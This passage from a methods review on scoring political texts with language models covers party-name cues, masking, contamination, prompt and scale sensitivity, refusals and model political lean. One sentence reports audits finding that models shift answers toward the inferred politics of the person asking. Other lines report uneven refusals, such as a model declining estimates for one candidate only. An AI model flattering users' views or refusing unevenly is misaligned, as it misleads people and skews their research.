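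Stronger models do better at this. In the *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues repeat the exercise with GPT-4o and get correlations with the experts of 0.92 for 2009 and 0.93 for 2019. These are as high as the best result Benoit and colleagues got from actual manifestos. The two studies cover different parties, and one measures general left–right position while the other measures single issues, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. Still, a correlation above 0.9 with experts is not evidence that a model used the text.

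Like the model's scores, the experts' ratings for 2009 agreed poorly with the manifesto scores, with a correlation of just 0.44. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's scores reflect what parties are known for more than their policies, and that the experts may have similar biases.

Models seem to recall the order of parties more reliably than the distances between them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties, again without any text. The questions were about emphasis, measured by how much of its manifesto a party gave to an issue, so the results may not carry over to left–right position. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right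 only 22.4% of the time, while answering "not a stated priority" to every question would have scored 37.9%. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels, so the errors evidently came from not knowing the levels rather than from trouble using the scale.

If recall works for left–right position as it does for emphasis, scores based on recall will correlate well with the reference scores but have large errors. Validation studies usually report the correlation but often omit the size of the errors.

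### When recall helps and when it misleads

Recall is useful when the question is about a party rather than a particular document. Someone who wants to know roughly where the main Portuguese parties stand has no reason to keep the model from using what it learned about them in training. Recall can also help estimate party positions before the 1990s, when researchers ran hardly any expert surveys.

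Relying on a party's reputation becomes an error when researchers want to know whether the party has moved. Suppose a party has a reputation of 6 on a seven-point immigration scale, and its new manifesto stands at 4. If the model gives the reputation a weight $w$ of 0.5, the manifesto scores 5, which shows only half of the move. As long as the reputation in the training data stays the same, the measured change is $1-w$ times the real one. A researcher who checked the scores of forty parties against experts might never notice the error, because the other 39 parties' positions still matched their reputations. The same problem affects politicians who break with their party.

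Di Leo and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5's name-only scores tracked parties' movements between consecutive European elections from 1979 to 2019. In most periods, changes in the scores had no detectable correlation with the changes recorded by experts, voters or manifesto coders, even though each prompt specified the year. But the changes recorded by voters and manifesto coders mostly didn't match the experts' either. Without a good benchmark for movement, it's unclear how much of the failure is due to the model. The result is still a good reason not to use name-only scores to study how parties change.

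### The party-cue experiments

A direct way to estimate the influence of reputation is to keep the text the same and change the stated author. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, did this with human coders. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and removed anything that identified the party. They then randomly added a party cue or none, so a coder might see "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence with a different party's name. Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or neutral or unclear.

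The coders judged statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the name of the radical-right Freedom Party. The names of the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right People's Party made no difference. Coders seemed to rely on the party name mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, using the same statements and instructions. A person who has seen a statement once can't judge it afresh under another name, but a model can if each prompt starts a new session. Every model therefore labelled all 200 statements five times, once with each of the four party names and once with none. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran the whole set ten times and kept each model's most frequent label. Compared with the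 version without a party, the names changed the share of each label by these percentage points:

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The name of the People's Party had a smaller negative effect, which was statistically clear only when the analysis accounted for differences between the statements. So the names of centrist parties affected the models, though they had no effect on people.

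The figures in the table can't be compared directly with the results for people. The table averages over all the statements, including many so clear that a name could hardly change the label, while the results for people estimate the effect on a typical statement. An earlier version of the study, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, measures the effect in the same way for both. The Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for human coders and by 45.6 for the models. The published coefficients imply that the models' probability of labelling a typical statement positive rose from about 14% to 60%.

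The models' errors were also more one-sided. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while the human coders changed similar shares in both directions. A one-sided shift doesn't cancel out over many statements, as human inconsistency partly does. Running the model again doesn't reveal the shift either. The two Llama models were highly reliable, giving nearly identical labels in all ten runs, but the name still swayed them.

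Vallejo Vera and Driggers then told the models to ignore the party. The party names still had effects of similar size, and those of the Greens and Social Democrats pushed the labels even further towards positive. The instruction is therefore a poor substitute for deleting the name.

The effect depended on the topic, though. In a second test, Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive topics, and found no systematic difference between the parties. A party's name seems to matter when the training data links the party to a definite position on the topic, as it does for the Freedom Party and immigration.

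All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment covers one country and one divisive issue. Current models may well be better at following the instruction to ignore the party, but a researcher shouldn't assume this without testing.

Using the name makes the label more accurate if the name is genuine and the model's expectations about the party are correct. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But nobody can inspect the model's expectations, and they may change with the next version. They also make the labels circular in a study of how much parties differ, because part of the measured difference comes from the names.

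### Taking the names out

Benoit and colleagues found that removing party names had almost no effect on the scores. Their method scores short summaries of manifestos, and many of them mention the party. They used Claude to find party names and abbreviations in GPT-4o's summaries, replaced each with a placeholder and had GPT-4o score the summaries again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99 overall. By issue, the correlation ranged from 0.95 for the European Union to 0.99 for economic and social policy.

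Only 49% of the summaries contained the names, so about half of the comparison is between two scores for exactly the same text, which inflates the correlation. If the scores for the unchanged half matched perfectly and the two halves were otherwise similar, the correlation for the masked half would be about twice as far from 1, which puts it at about 0.98 overall and 0.90 for the European Union. Even by this stricter estimate, the names made very little difference to most scores.

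This is compatible with the Austrian result, mainly because a summary is so much clearer than a sentence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior knowledge with new evidence, shows why this matters:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{strength of the text}$$

Suppose that 80% of a party's statements on immigration are positive and 20% are negative. If an ambiguous sentence could equally well come from either side, a coder who knows the party should put the chance that it is positive at 80%. A coder who doesn't know the party, and starts from even odds, should say 50%. If a passage is 50 times more likely to come from an opponent of immigration than from a supporter, the first coder should say 7% and the second 2%. Knowing the party therefore moves the judgement by 30 points for the ambiguous sentence and by about five for the clear passage.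 A summary of 300 to 400 words on a single issue will usually be more like the clear passage.

The two tests also handled names differently. Benoit and colleagues removed the true name, which normally fits the text. In the earlier formula, $r$ was therefore already close to $t$, so the score would barely change even if $w$ were large. Vallejo Vera and Driggers attached names at random, so the name often didn't match the text. Putting the Freedom Party's name on a summary of the Greens' manifesto would be a harder test of the summary method than leaving the name out.

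Masking the summary may also come too late to remove the influence of what the model knew about the party. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from full manifestos that still included the names, and when a manifesto didn't address an issue, the model tended to infer a position from the rest of the document. Knowledge of the party could have influenced that inference, which would remain in the summary after the name was masked. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that GPT-4o's scoring step made little use of the party names. Benoit and colleagues go further and call the result "compelling evidence that leakage is not present", where leakage means that the model draws on information memorised in training. They didn't repeat the test with Claude or Gemini.

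### Recognising an author without a name

A text can also identify its author without naming anyone. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, replaced the leaders' and parties' names, campaign hashtags, and user handles. A simple keyword rule still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders. For instance, a post that speaks for the government can only come from Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. This also complicates experiments that swap names, because some of the resulting combinations of name and post make no sense.

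Asking a model to guess who is behind a masked text shows how well the masking works. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies how models treat countries in conflict, includes such a test. With only the countries' names replaced, the model GLM-4.7 correctly picked both countries from a list of candidates in 45% of the pairs in active conflict. With capitals, leaders, nationalities and well-known places also replaced, the share fell to 10%. Benoit and colleagues masked only the names and abbreviations of parties, which is closer to the weaker masking. Political texts may be easier or harder to recognise than countries, and a simple way to find out would be to ask the model to name the party behind each masked summary.

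Thorough masking also removes information that the model could legitimately use. If a score changes after masking, the cause may be the lost reputation or the lost content. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) separates the two with a control model whose training ended before the events in question. The control never learned the outcomes, so any drop in its performance comes from the missing information. If masking lowered a current model's accuracy by 12 points and the control's by 5, one could attribute about 7 points to memory.

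It's hard to find a control model that has never come across a major party. *Poli-Bias* offers invented cases as an alternative. Masking changed its scores by 0.25 points for real pairs of countries and by 0.05 for fictional ones, about which a model can have no prior views. A study of manifestos could similarly use statements from invented parties. This would show how much of a change comes from the placeholders themselves, though it wouldn't separate prejudice about a real party from useful knowledge of it.

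### Texts and benchmarks from after the training cutoff

Another approach is to use texts that the model can't have seen. Le Mens and Gallego had GPT-4 score tweets published after its training cutoff, with a prompt that identified the author only as a member of the US Congress. People also rated the tweets after the cutoff, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the ratings. The same can't be assumed for every model in the study, because the training data of some, such as GPT-4o, ran to late 2023.

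Even when a tweet is new, the model may already know the politician who wrote it. Wording and slogans may also reveal the author's party, and the party's reputation may then influence the score. The best evidence against this explanation is that the model's scores agree with human ratings within each party, since a model that only recognised Republicans could not rank their tweets by ideology.

Testing on later elections proves much less when the model sees only party names. Di Leo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score parties for 2022 and 2023, after its training data ended, and compared the results with manifesto scores. Among elections held after the cutoff, the correlation was about 0.5, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for the years the training data covered. The training data can't have included the new manifestos, but the scores were about as accurate as before because most parties stay near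 their old positions, which makes a party's reputation a fair predictor of its next manifesto.

A more specific worry is contamination, where the benchmark itself was in the training data and a model could repeat the published scores. Di Leo and colleagues looked for data files from the main party datasets in 103 releases of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. They found mostly codebooks and other documentation, and concluded that the risk was small. The search can't rule out contamination in models such as GPT-4o, because their developers don't publish the training data. It could also miss scores copied into an article or posted elsewhere.

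Benoit and colleagues argue that their models could hardly have copied the expert scores, because the surveys used scales of 11 or 20 points and the models had to answer on a seven-point scale. The different scales make it unlikely that a model reproduced the exact numbers, but it could still have reproduced the order of the parties, which is enough for a high correlation. Benoit and colleagues also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT whether they might be drawing on the survey data, and cite Gemini's answer that it would not. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't look up what was in its training data or observe how it arrives at a score.

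The coalition test described earlier guards better against copying. But even when there are no published scores to copy, a model may be scoring a party's reputation instead of the text. It can learn from ordinary news reports that a party is on the far right, without seeing the survey in which experts gave it a 9.

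## How much do scores change with the prompt, the scale and the model?

The same text can get a different score if another researcher chooses the model, instructions, categories and scale, or if the company behind the model replaces it with a new version. Researchers have to measure these effects separately, because running one prompt ten times doesn't show what score another prompt or scale would have produced.

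### Running the same prompt again

Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the tax sentence from earlier could score 6 on one run and 5 on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. Benoit and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all their models and fixed the random seed where they could, but some outputs still varied slightly between runs.

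Some newer models don't offer this precaution. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ignores any temperature the user sets, and that OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when a model reasons before answering. With such models, the only way to measure how much the scores vary is to score the same texts several times.

Identical answers on every run are only weak evidence that a model is reliable. The Llama models in the party-cue experiment were almost perfectly consistent across runs, but the party names still influenced their answers.

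### Rewording the prompt

Benoit and colleagues tried nine openings for their scoring prompt, combining three roles (such as "You are a professor of economics") with three kinds of encouragement (such as "This will be fun!"). Three models scored 16 manifestos on six issues with each opening, which gave 2,592 scores. Of these, 157 (6%) differed from the score that most of the nine openings produced, nearly all by one point on the seven-point scale. Almost half of the 157 came from cases where the openings had split 5–4 or 6–3.

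Rewording the question itself can have a much larger effect. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature zero to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 for GPT-4o mini, depending on the prompt, and from 0.39 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini's best prompt told it to "examine the meaning of the question" and identify the type of answer. Its worst prompt asked what kind of answer the person asking the question would expect.

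Liu calls the stability of labels across equivalent prompts inter-prompt reliability. The measure is the share of texts to which two prompts give the same label:

$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\right]$$

PAR stands for pairwise agreement rate, $N$ is the number of texts and $p_i(x)$ is the label that text $x$ gets with prompt $i$. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. For GPT-4o mini, PAR averaged 0.71 over all pairs of prompts.

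In a second task, the models rated how true 1,200 fact-checked statements were, on a six-step scale. Accuracy varied little between prompts. With partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 on all of them. Liu concludes that labels are more stable when a task draws on a model's factual knowledge. But agreement on single statements was much weaker than those averages suggest, as pairs of prompts produced exactly the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

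As a remedy, Liu proposes labeling each text with several prompts and keeping the most common label. On the question task, voting among ten prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement from 0.71 to 0.95 and its accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost.

Neither task involved ideology, and both models are small and date from 2024, so these ranges can't be used as estimates for political scores. They show that setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop the prompt's wording from changing the results.

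The two sets of results are compatible because the nine openings did not change the instructions, and every prompt still contained the same description of the seven points. Other researchers have also found that such additions have small or unpredictable effects. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report that assigning the model a role matters little compared with stating explicit classification rules. McLaren, Cross and Schoonvelde (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested roles and step-by-step reasoning on four political science tasks. The effects depended heavily on the task and the model, and some were harmful.

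### Changing the definitions or the examples

Political scientists define each category in a codebook. A model could ignore the codebook and still label most texts correctly, because category names like "welfare" suggest roughly the right meaning. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) therefore proposed checking whether a model can follow a codebook before measuring its accuracy. They assembled three codebooks with human-labelled texts, on protests, political violence and party manifestos.

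Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used this material to test whether models rely on category names or definitions. They moved each definition to a different category, so the definition of welfare expansion might appear under the name for environmental protection. A model that follows the definitions should then label a welfare sentence as environmental protection. Mistral-7B, choosing among 49 manifesto categories, followed the moved definitions for 3% of sentences. It gave the usual label for 30% and some other valid label for 58%, and the remaining answers were invalid. In a smaller test on 200 sentences, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B never followed the moved definitions and gave the usual label about half the time.

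This is a harsh test, since a human coder might also assume that such a codebook contained a printing error. Researchers normally narrow or widen a definition rather than replace it. Still, someone who defines "right-wing" in purely economic terms should check that the model isn't applying the everyday meaning. High accuracy wouldn't rule that out, because both meanings give most texts the same label.

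Labelled examples affected the results more than definitions did. When Mishra and colleagues added the eight most similar human-labelled sentences to the prompt, Mistral's F1 on manifestos rose from 0.40 to 0.55. Giving each sentence the most common label among those eight examples, without using a language model, achieved three quarters of this gain. The examples also determined which scheme the model followed. When the definitions were changed but the examples kept their usual labels, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. A researcher who revises a definition but keeps the old examples may therefore get labels that follow the old definition.

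Similarly, fine-tuning made two models agree more with the usual labels on all three datasets, but it didn't reliably make them follow the moved definitions.

Clearer definitions can still help a lot. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, labeled texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. When the students judged whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, and several recent models agreed with the students nearly as well as the students agreed with each other. Two small models from 2024 did worse with the longer instructions.

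### Changing the rating scale

Jo and colleagues tested the effect of the scale by changing only that part of the prompt. Five models from 2026 (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles on each of 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, accepted either decimals or only whole numbers, and either were centred on zero (such as −5 to +5) or had no negative numbers (such as 0 to 10). The models also rated the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments.

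To make the scores comparable, Jo and colleagues converted each one to a range from 0 to 1. If a scale runs from $a$ to $b$, a raw score $r$ becomes $z = (r-a)/(b-a)$. They then compared pairs of scales that differ in only one feature. For two such scales $s$ and $t$, write $z_s(x)$ and $z_t(x)$ for the converted scores of text $x$. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between them over all $N$ texts:

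$$\text{numerical sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left|z_s(x) - z_t(x)\right|$$

Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that end up in a different category:

$$\text{semantic sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[g(z_s(x)) \neq g(z_t(x))\right]$$

The function $g$ divides the range into equal thirds, which for political leaning are left, centre and right. If a sentence gets a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, its converted scores are 0.25 and 0.40. The score changes by 0.15, and the label changes from left to centre.

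| Task | Texts that change category when one feature of the scale changes |
|---|---|
| Political leaning | 13–15% |
| Sentiment | 8–10% |
| Toxicity | 29–40% |
| Average of the three tasks | 18–20% |

The ranges cover three features of the scale: whether it uses decimals or whole numbers, how many points it has, and whether it includes negative numbers. Averaged over the three tasks, the converted scores moved by 0.09 to 0.10. Toxicity raises both averages, so the figure to use for political leaning is 13–15%.

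Some of these changes would happen even with a perfectly consistent rater. Suppose a rater always places a certain sentence 0.3 of the way from left to right, then rounds to the nearest available point. The sentence counts as left on whole-number scales with 5, 11 or 21 points, but as centre on a three-point scale, where the nearest point is the middle. Rounding can't explain changes in scores when only the sign changes, because a scale from −2 to +2 has as many points as one from 1 to 5. For political leaning, changing the sign had about as large an effect as changing the other features.

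Some of the 13–15% may also be ordinary variation between runs. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0, and neither formula subtracts the changes that a second run on the same scale would have produced. The effect of the scale itself is therefore probably somewhat smaller than reported.

For political leaning, slightly more texts changed category with a detailed rubric than without one. The rubric described left-wing, neutral and right-wing evidence on five dimensions, including economic policy, social values and support for particular politicians, and the model had to score each dimension before giving an overall score. Across all three tasks, raising the open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level cut category changes by only 2.6 percentage points when the sign of the scale changed, and not at all when the number of points changed.

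The share of news sentences that fell in the centre also varied with the scale, from 44% to 67%. Estimates of how much news is politically neutral could therefore differ widely for the same sentences.

It's harder to say which scale is best. Agreement with the dataset's labels was highest on three-point scales, with an average F1 of 0.58 for whole-number scores, and fell to 0.48 with 21 points. But the labels are ratings of the outlets, not the sentences. Dividing each scale into thirds also puts longer scales at a disadvantage, because a mildly left-wing score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 20 counts as centre.

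The choice of scale affects people's answers too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, even though the descriptions of the two ends did not change.

### Changing the model or its version

How well models agree depends on the task. Licht and colleagues had several Llama and Qwen models score texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as fear of immigration. The scores agreed moderately at best, even between models from the same family. In the study by Benoit and colleagues, the three models agreed much better on party positions, except on decentralisation, where their alpha was 0.57.

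Benoit and colleagues repeated the procedure with three downloadable models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. These models' average scores correlated with those of the original three at 0.92 to 0.96 on five issues and at 0.78 on decentralisation. Individual models differed more. On the environment, Llama's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 and Gemma's at 0.86, so a researcher who had used only one model might have judged the method quite differently.

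Benoit and colleagues tested the effect of time by running the original three models again after three months. The new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.92 to 0.98 on five issues, and at 0.69 on decentralisation. By then, Claude and GPT-4o had newer versions, but Gemini did not. This is good evidence that small updates matter little for most issues, but it can't show what happens when a 2026 model replaces one from 2024. Storing the files of a downloadable model avoids this problem because later researchers can use exactly the same version.

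### Why some studies find stable scores and others don't

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use different statistics. Benoit and colleagues report correlations, while Jo and colleagues count category changes, and many texts can change category even when the correlation is very high. For example, if scores follow a bell curve and are divided into three equally large groups, two runs that correlate at 0.97 will put about 14% of the texts in different groups. At a correlation of 0.92, about 23% will differ. Most of the texts that switch are near a boundary, where a small change in score is enough to move them.

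Benoit and colleagues also averaged up to 18 scores per party and issue before comparing them, which cancels out many small deviations, whereas Jo and colleagues compared single scores for single sentences.

Clear texts get more stable labels, too. A summary of a party's immigration policy usually takes a clear position, while a single news sentence may have no political leaning. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their 13 models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer yes. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, disagreement was 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts that divided the coders.

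Anchored scales, which describe each point in words, may be another reason. Benoit and colleagues used seven-point scales that spell out a policy for every point. On taxation, for instance, a 6 means low public spending with low taxes. These scales did better than the 11-point scales in the trial runs, but they also had fewer points, so the improvement can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. Licht and colleagues found that describing the points did not consistently improve results compared with giving five examples. Jo and colleagues also labelled the points on their whole-number scales, but a label like "far left" is much vaguer than a description of a tax policy. Concrete anchors probably help, though none of these studies isolates their effect.

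### Missing answers

Sometimes a model gives no score. It may return NA because the text takes no position, refuse to answer, or write something that the software can't convert into a score. Models differ in how often they do each.

In the manifesto study by Benoit and colleagues, 21% of the scores based on Claude's summaries were missing, compared with 16% for Gemini's and 9% for GPT-4o's. Claude's summaries led to the most missing scores on immigration (42%), but Gemini's led to the most on social policy (38%). In a small trial, skipping the summaries raised Claude's share of NA answers from 5% to 46%, but GPT-4o's only from 19% to 31%.

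The share of invalid answers can vary just as much between models. In the 200-sentence manifesto test by Mishra and colleagues, 43.5% of Gemma-7B's answers matched none of the available categories, while Llama-3.3-70B gave no invalid answers.

Evidence on outright refusals comes mostly from related tasks. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which tested for bias between nationalities, every confirmed refusal to give a rating came from one model, Llama 3.1. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for estimates about the 2024 US presidential candidates and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused to give them for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. If a model refused to score one party's texts more often than another's, a comparison of the parties would use an uneven selection of texts.

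Researchers sometimes want to count refusals too. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify political texts written by six models and included a separate category for refusals. The refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. Refusals can also make up most of a sample. In a check on 700 chatbot answers in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judge models classified 527 as refusals and disagreed about the label of another 28, which left 145 to score.

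Dropping missing answers without reporting them can make one model look more extreme than another. Suppose two models would both score five texts at 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, but one returns NA instead of the neutral score, 4. Its average is 2.5, and the other model's is 3.4. Comparing the models only on texts that both scored removes this difference, but the result applies only to those texts. Researchers should therefore report NA answers, refusals and invalid answers separately for each model.

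### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces only the kinds of error that vary among the scores being averaged. Suppose a researcher uses $m$ models, gives each the same $p$ prompts and runs every combination $r$ times. In a simple version, where a prompt affects every model in the same way, the error variance of the average is

$$V = C + \frac{M}{m} + \frac{P}{p} + \frac{R}{mpr}$$

$M$, $P$ and $R$ are the error variances due to the choice of model, the choice of prompt and the individual run. $C$ is the variance of the error that all the scores share. If $M$, $P$ and $R$ are each 1, averaging 100 runs of one prompt on one model gives a score with error variance $C + 2.01$. Averaging one run of each of five prompts on each of five models gives $C + 0.44$ with a quarter of the calls. If every run uses the same scale, the scale's effect remains part of $C$.

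Because of $C$, voting can make a biased model more consistent without making it more accurate, as Liu warns. Adding models helps less than adding experts would, because models aren't independent of one another and often share political tendencies (*The Model as One Rater Among Several*, 2026).

Averaging can also hide important disagreements. Suppose half the models score a satirical column 6 out of 7, which fits a literal reading, and the other half score it 2, which fits a satirical one. The average is 4, so a news site that used it would label the column centrist, although none of the models did. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review the texts on which models disagree, since these often have more than one defensible reading.

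## Do a model's own political leanings tilt its labels?

Language models tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questions, but this doesn't show that they mislabel other people's texts, for instance by scoring conservative articles as more extreme than they are. The only way to find out is to examine the labels and check whether the errors run consistently in one direction.

### How models answer political questions

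There is plenty of evidence that language models lean left. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the models scored left of centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found the same for six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three instruments. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with parliamentary records and placed the models on the left or in the centre.

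The lean can change with the prompt, though. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the models' answers moved strongly to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican.

A model's measured leaning also depends on the test used. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about policy proposals. Their answers generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones. He then gave eight flagship models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and had them vote yes or no. Most of the eight were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

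A model's political position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a link. Some votes may also reflect memorized results, since GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, some of which were held in 2021. Still, if a lean measured on one political task doesn't carry over to another, it probably won't reliably predict how the model will label somebody else's text.

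### From a lean to a tilt

Write $t$ for a text's position, with higher numbers further right. The model's score is then

$$s = t + b + e$$

where $e$ is an error that varies from text to text and $b$ is the tilt, an error that pushes every score the same way. A left-leaning model could have a tilt of zero. It can learn from its training data which positions people call conservative, whatever positions its own answers favour.

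A model's political lean could tilt its labels if the model misplaces the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families rate their own default stance as centrist, although their answers to individual questions put them on the libertarian left. If such a model also used its own stance as the midpoint when scoring texts, $b$ would be positive and it would score a centrist column as mildly conservative. But some judge models score balanced text as left-leaning, so even the direction of the tilt doesn't follow from the lean.

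### Left-wing and right-wing stances

*Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024) tested whether models classify left-wing stances more accurately than right-wing ones. The study ran eight models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, with four prompts on three American datasets, which gives 32 comparisons per dataset.

On SemEval2016, a set of tweets about topics such as abortion and feminism, the models did better on left-wing stances in 29 of the 32 comparisons. On Elections2016, which contains tweets about the presidential candidates, they did better on right-wing stances in 24. Both tests used the same models, so a general tendency to classify one side better can't explain both results.

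A likelier explanation is how the datasets define left and right. In SemEval2016, every left-wing stance supports its target and every right-wing stance opposes it. A model that recognises support more easily than opposition would therefore do better on the left-wing tweets even if it had no political tilt. In Elections2016, the left includes stances for Clinton and against Trump, the right includes stances for Trump and against Clinton, and the left's advantage disappears. Ng and colleagues also tried having the models reason about a tweet's political bias before choosing a stance, but this didn't remove the gap. Few people would use these models now, but the same problem could affect a test of any model on SemEval2016.

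A more recent audit, *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Kotte had three small open models label tweets about abortion. According to the human labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against it. One model labeled 27.9% as against and the other two labeled 43.9% each, and all three used the neutral label too often. This looks like a left-wing tilt, because opposition to abortion is a conservative position in the United States. Kotte instead calls it neutrality bias, a drift away from strong positions of any kind. The data fit either reading, because abortion was the only topic and most of the tweets were on the conservative side. Repeating the test on a topic where most tweets take a strong liberal stance would help settle the question.

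### Sentiment as a shortcut

A model can also mislabel texts by giving too much weight to a cue that people treat more cautiously. In the AllSides study described earlier, Chatterjee estimated how much an article's ideology label depends on its sentiment toward particular topics. Llama-3.3-70B scored the sentiment, and Chatterjee coded the labels as 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. When sentiment toward Donald Trump was one standard deviation more positive, the AllSides staff's labels moved right by 0.043 and Llama's by 0.106, about two and a half times as much. After fine-tuning on the staff's labels, GPT-4o-mini's labels moved by 0.045, almost the same as the staff's.

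The shortcut works in both directions, since warmth toward Democratic politicians moved the labels left. It exaggerates without inherently favouring either side, but it can still tilt the totals if the coverage is lopsided. In a month when most articles about Trump are critical, a model that treats criticism of him as a sign of left-wing politics will make more errors toward the left than toward the right, and it is especially likely to mislabel his conservative critics.

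The size of the gap is uncertain because Llama also produced the sentiment scores, so its ideology labels may match them unusually well. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning avoids that problem. A second analysis compared the labels for articles with fairly negative and fairly positive sentiment toward Trump. The labels differed by 0.255 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.316 for Llama and 0.135 for the staff. But the 95% interval for the staff ran from about zero to 0.27, so only Llama's figure is clearly above it.

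Llama relied on sentiment the most, yet its labels matched the staff's somewhat more often than the untuned GPT-4o-mini's did, so accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The sentiment that models assign to a sentence also depends on whom it is about. For *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, such as one saying that the person "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The name should not change the label, but seven models, tested in six languages, rated the sentences more negatively when they named right-wing or far-right politicians and more positively when they named politicians of the left, centre-left and centre. The bias was stronger in larger models.

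This is good evidence of an error with a political direction, because the sentences are identical apart from the name. It doesn't show that the models' own leanings cause the error. Their training data may instead contain a lot of hostile coverage of far-right politicians. Like the effect of the party cues discussed earlier, this one depends on the name, and invented names made the labels more consistent.

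The two errors could reinforce each other. A model might rate a neutral report about a right-wing politician as negative, then label the report left-wing because of that rating. Neither study tested this.

### Correcting the model's output

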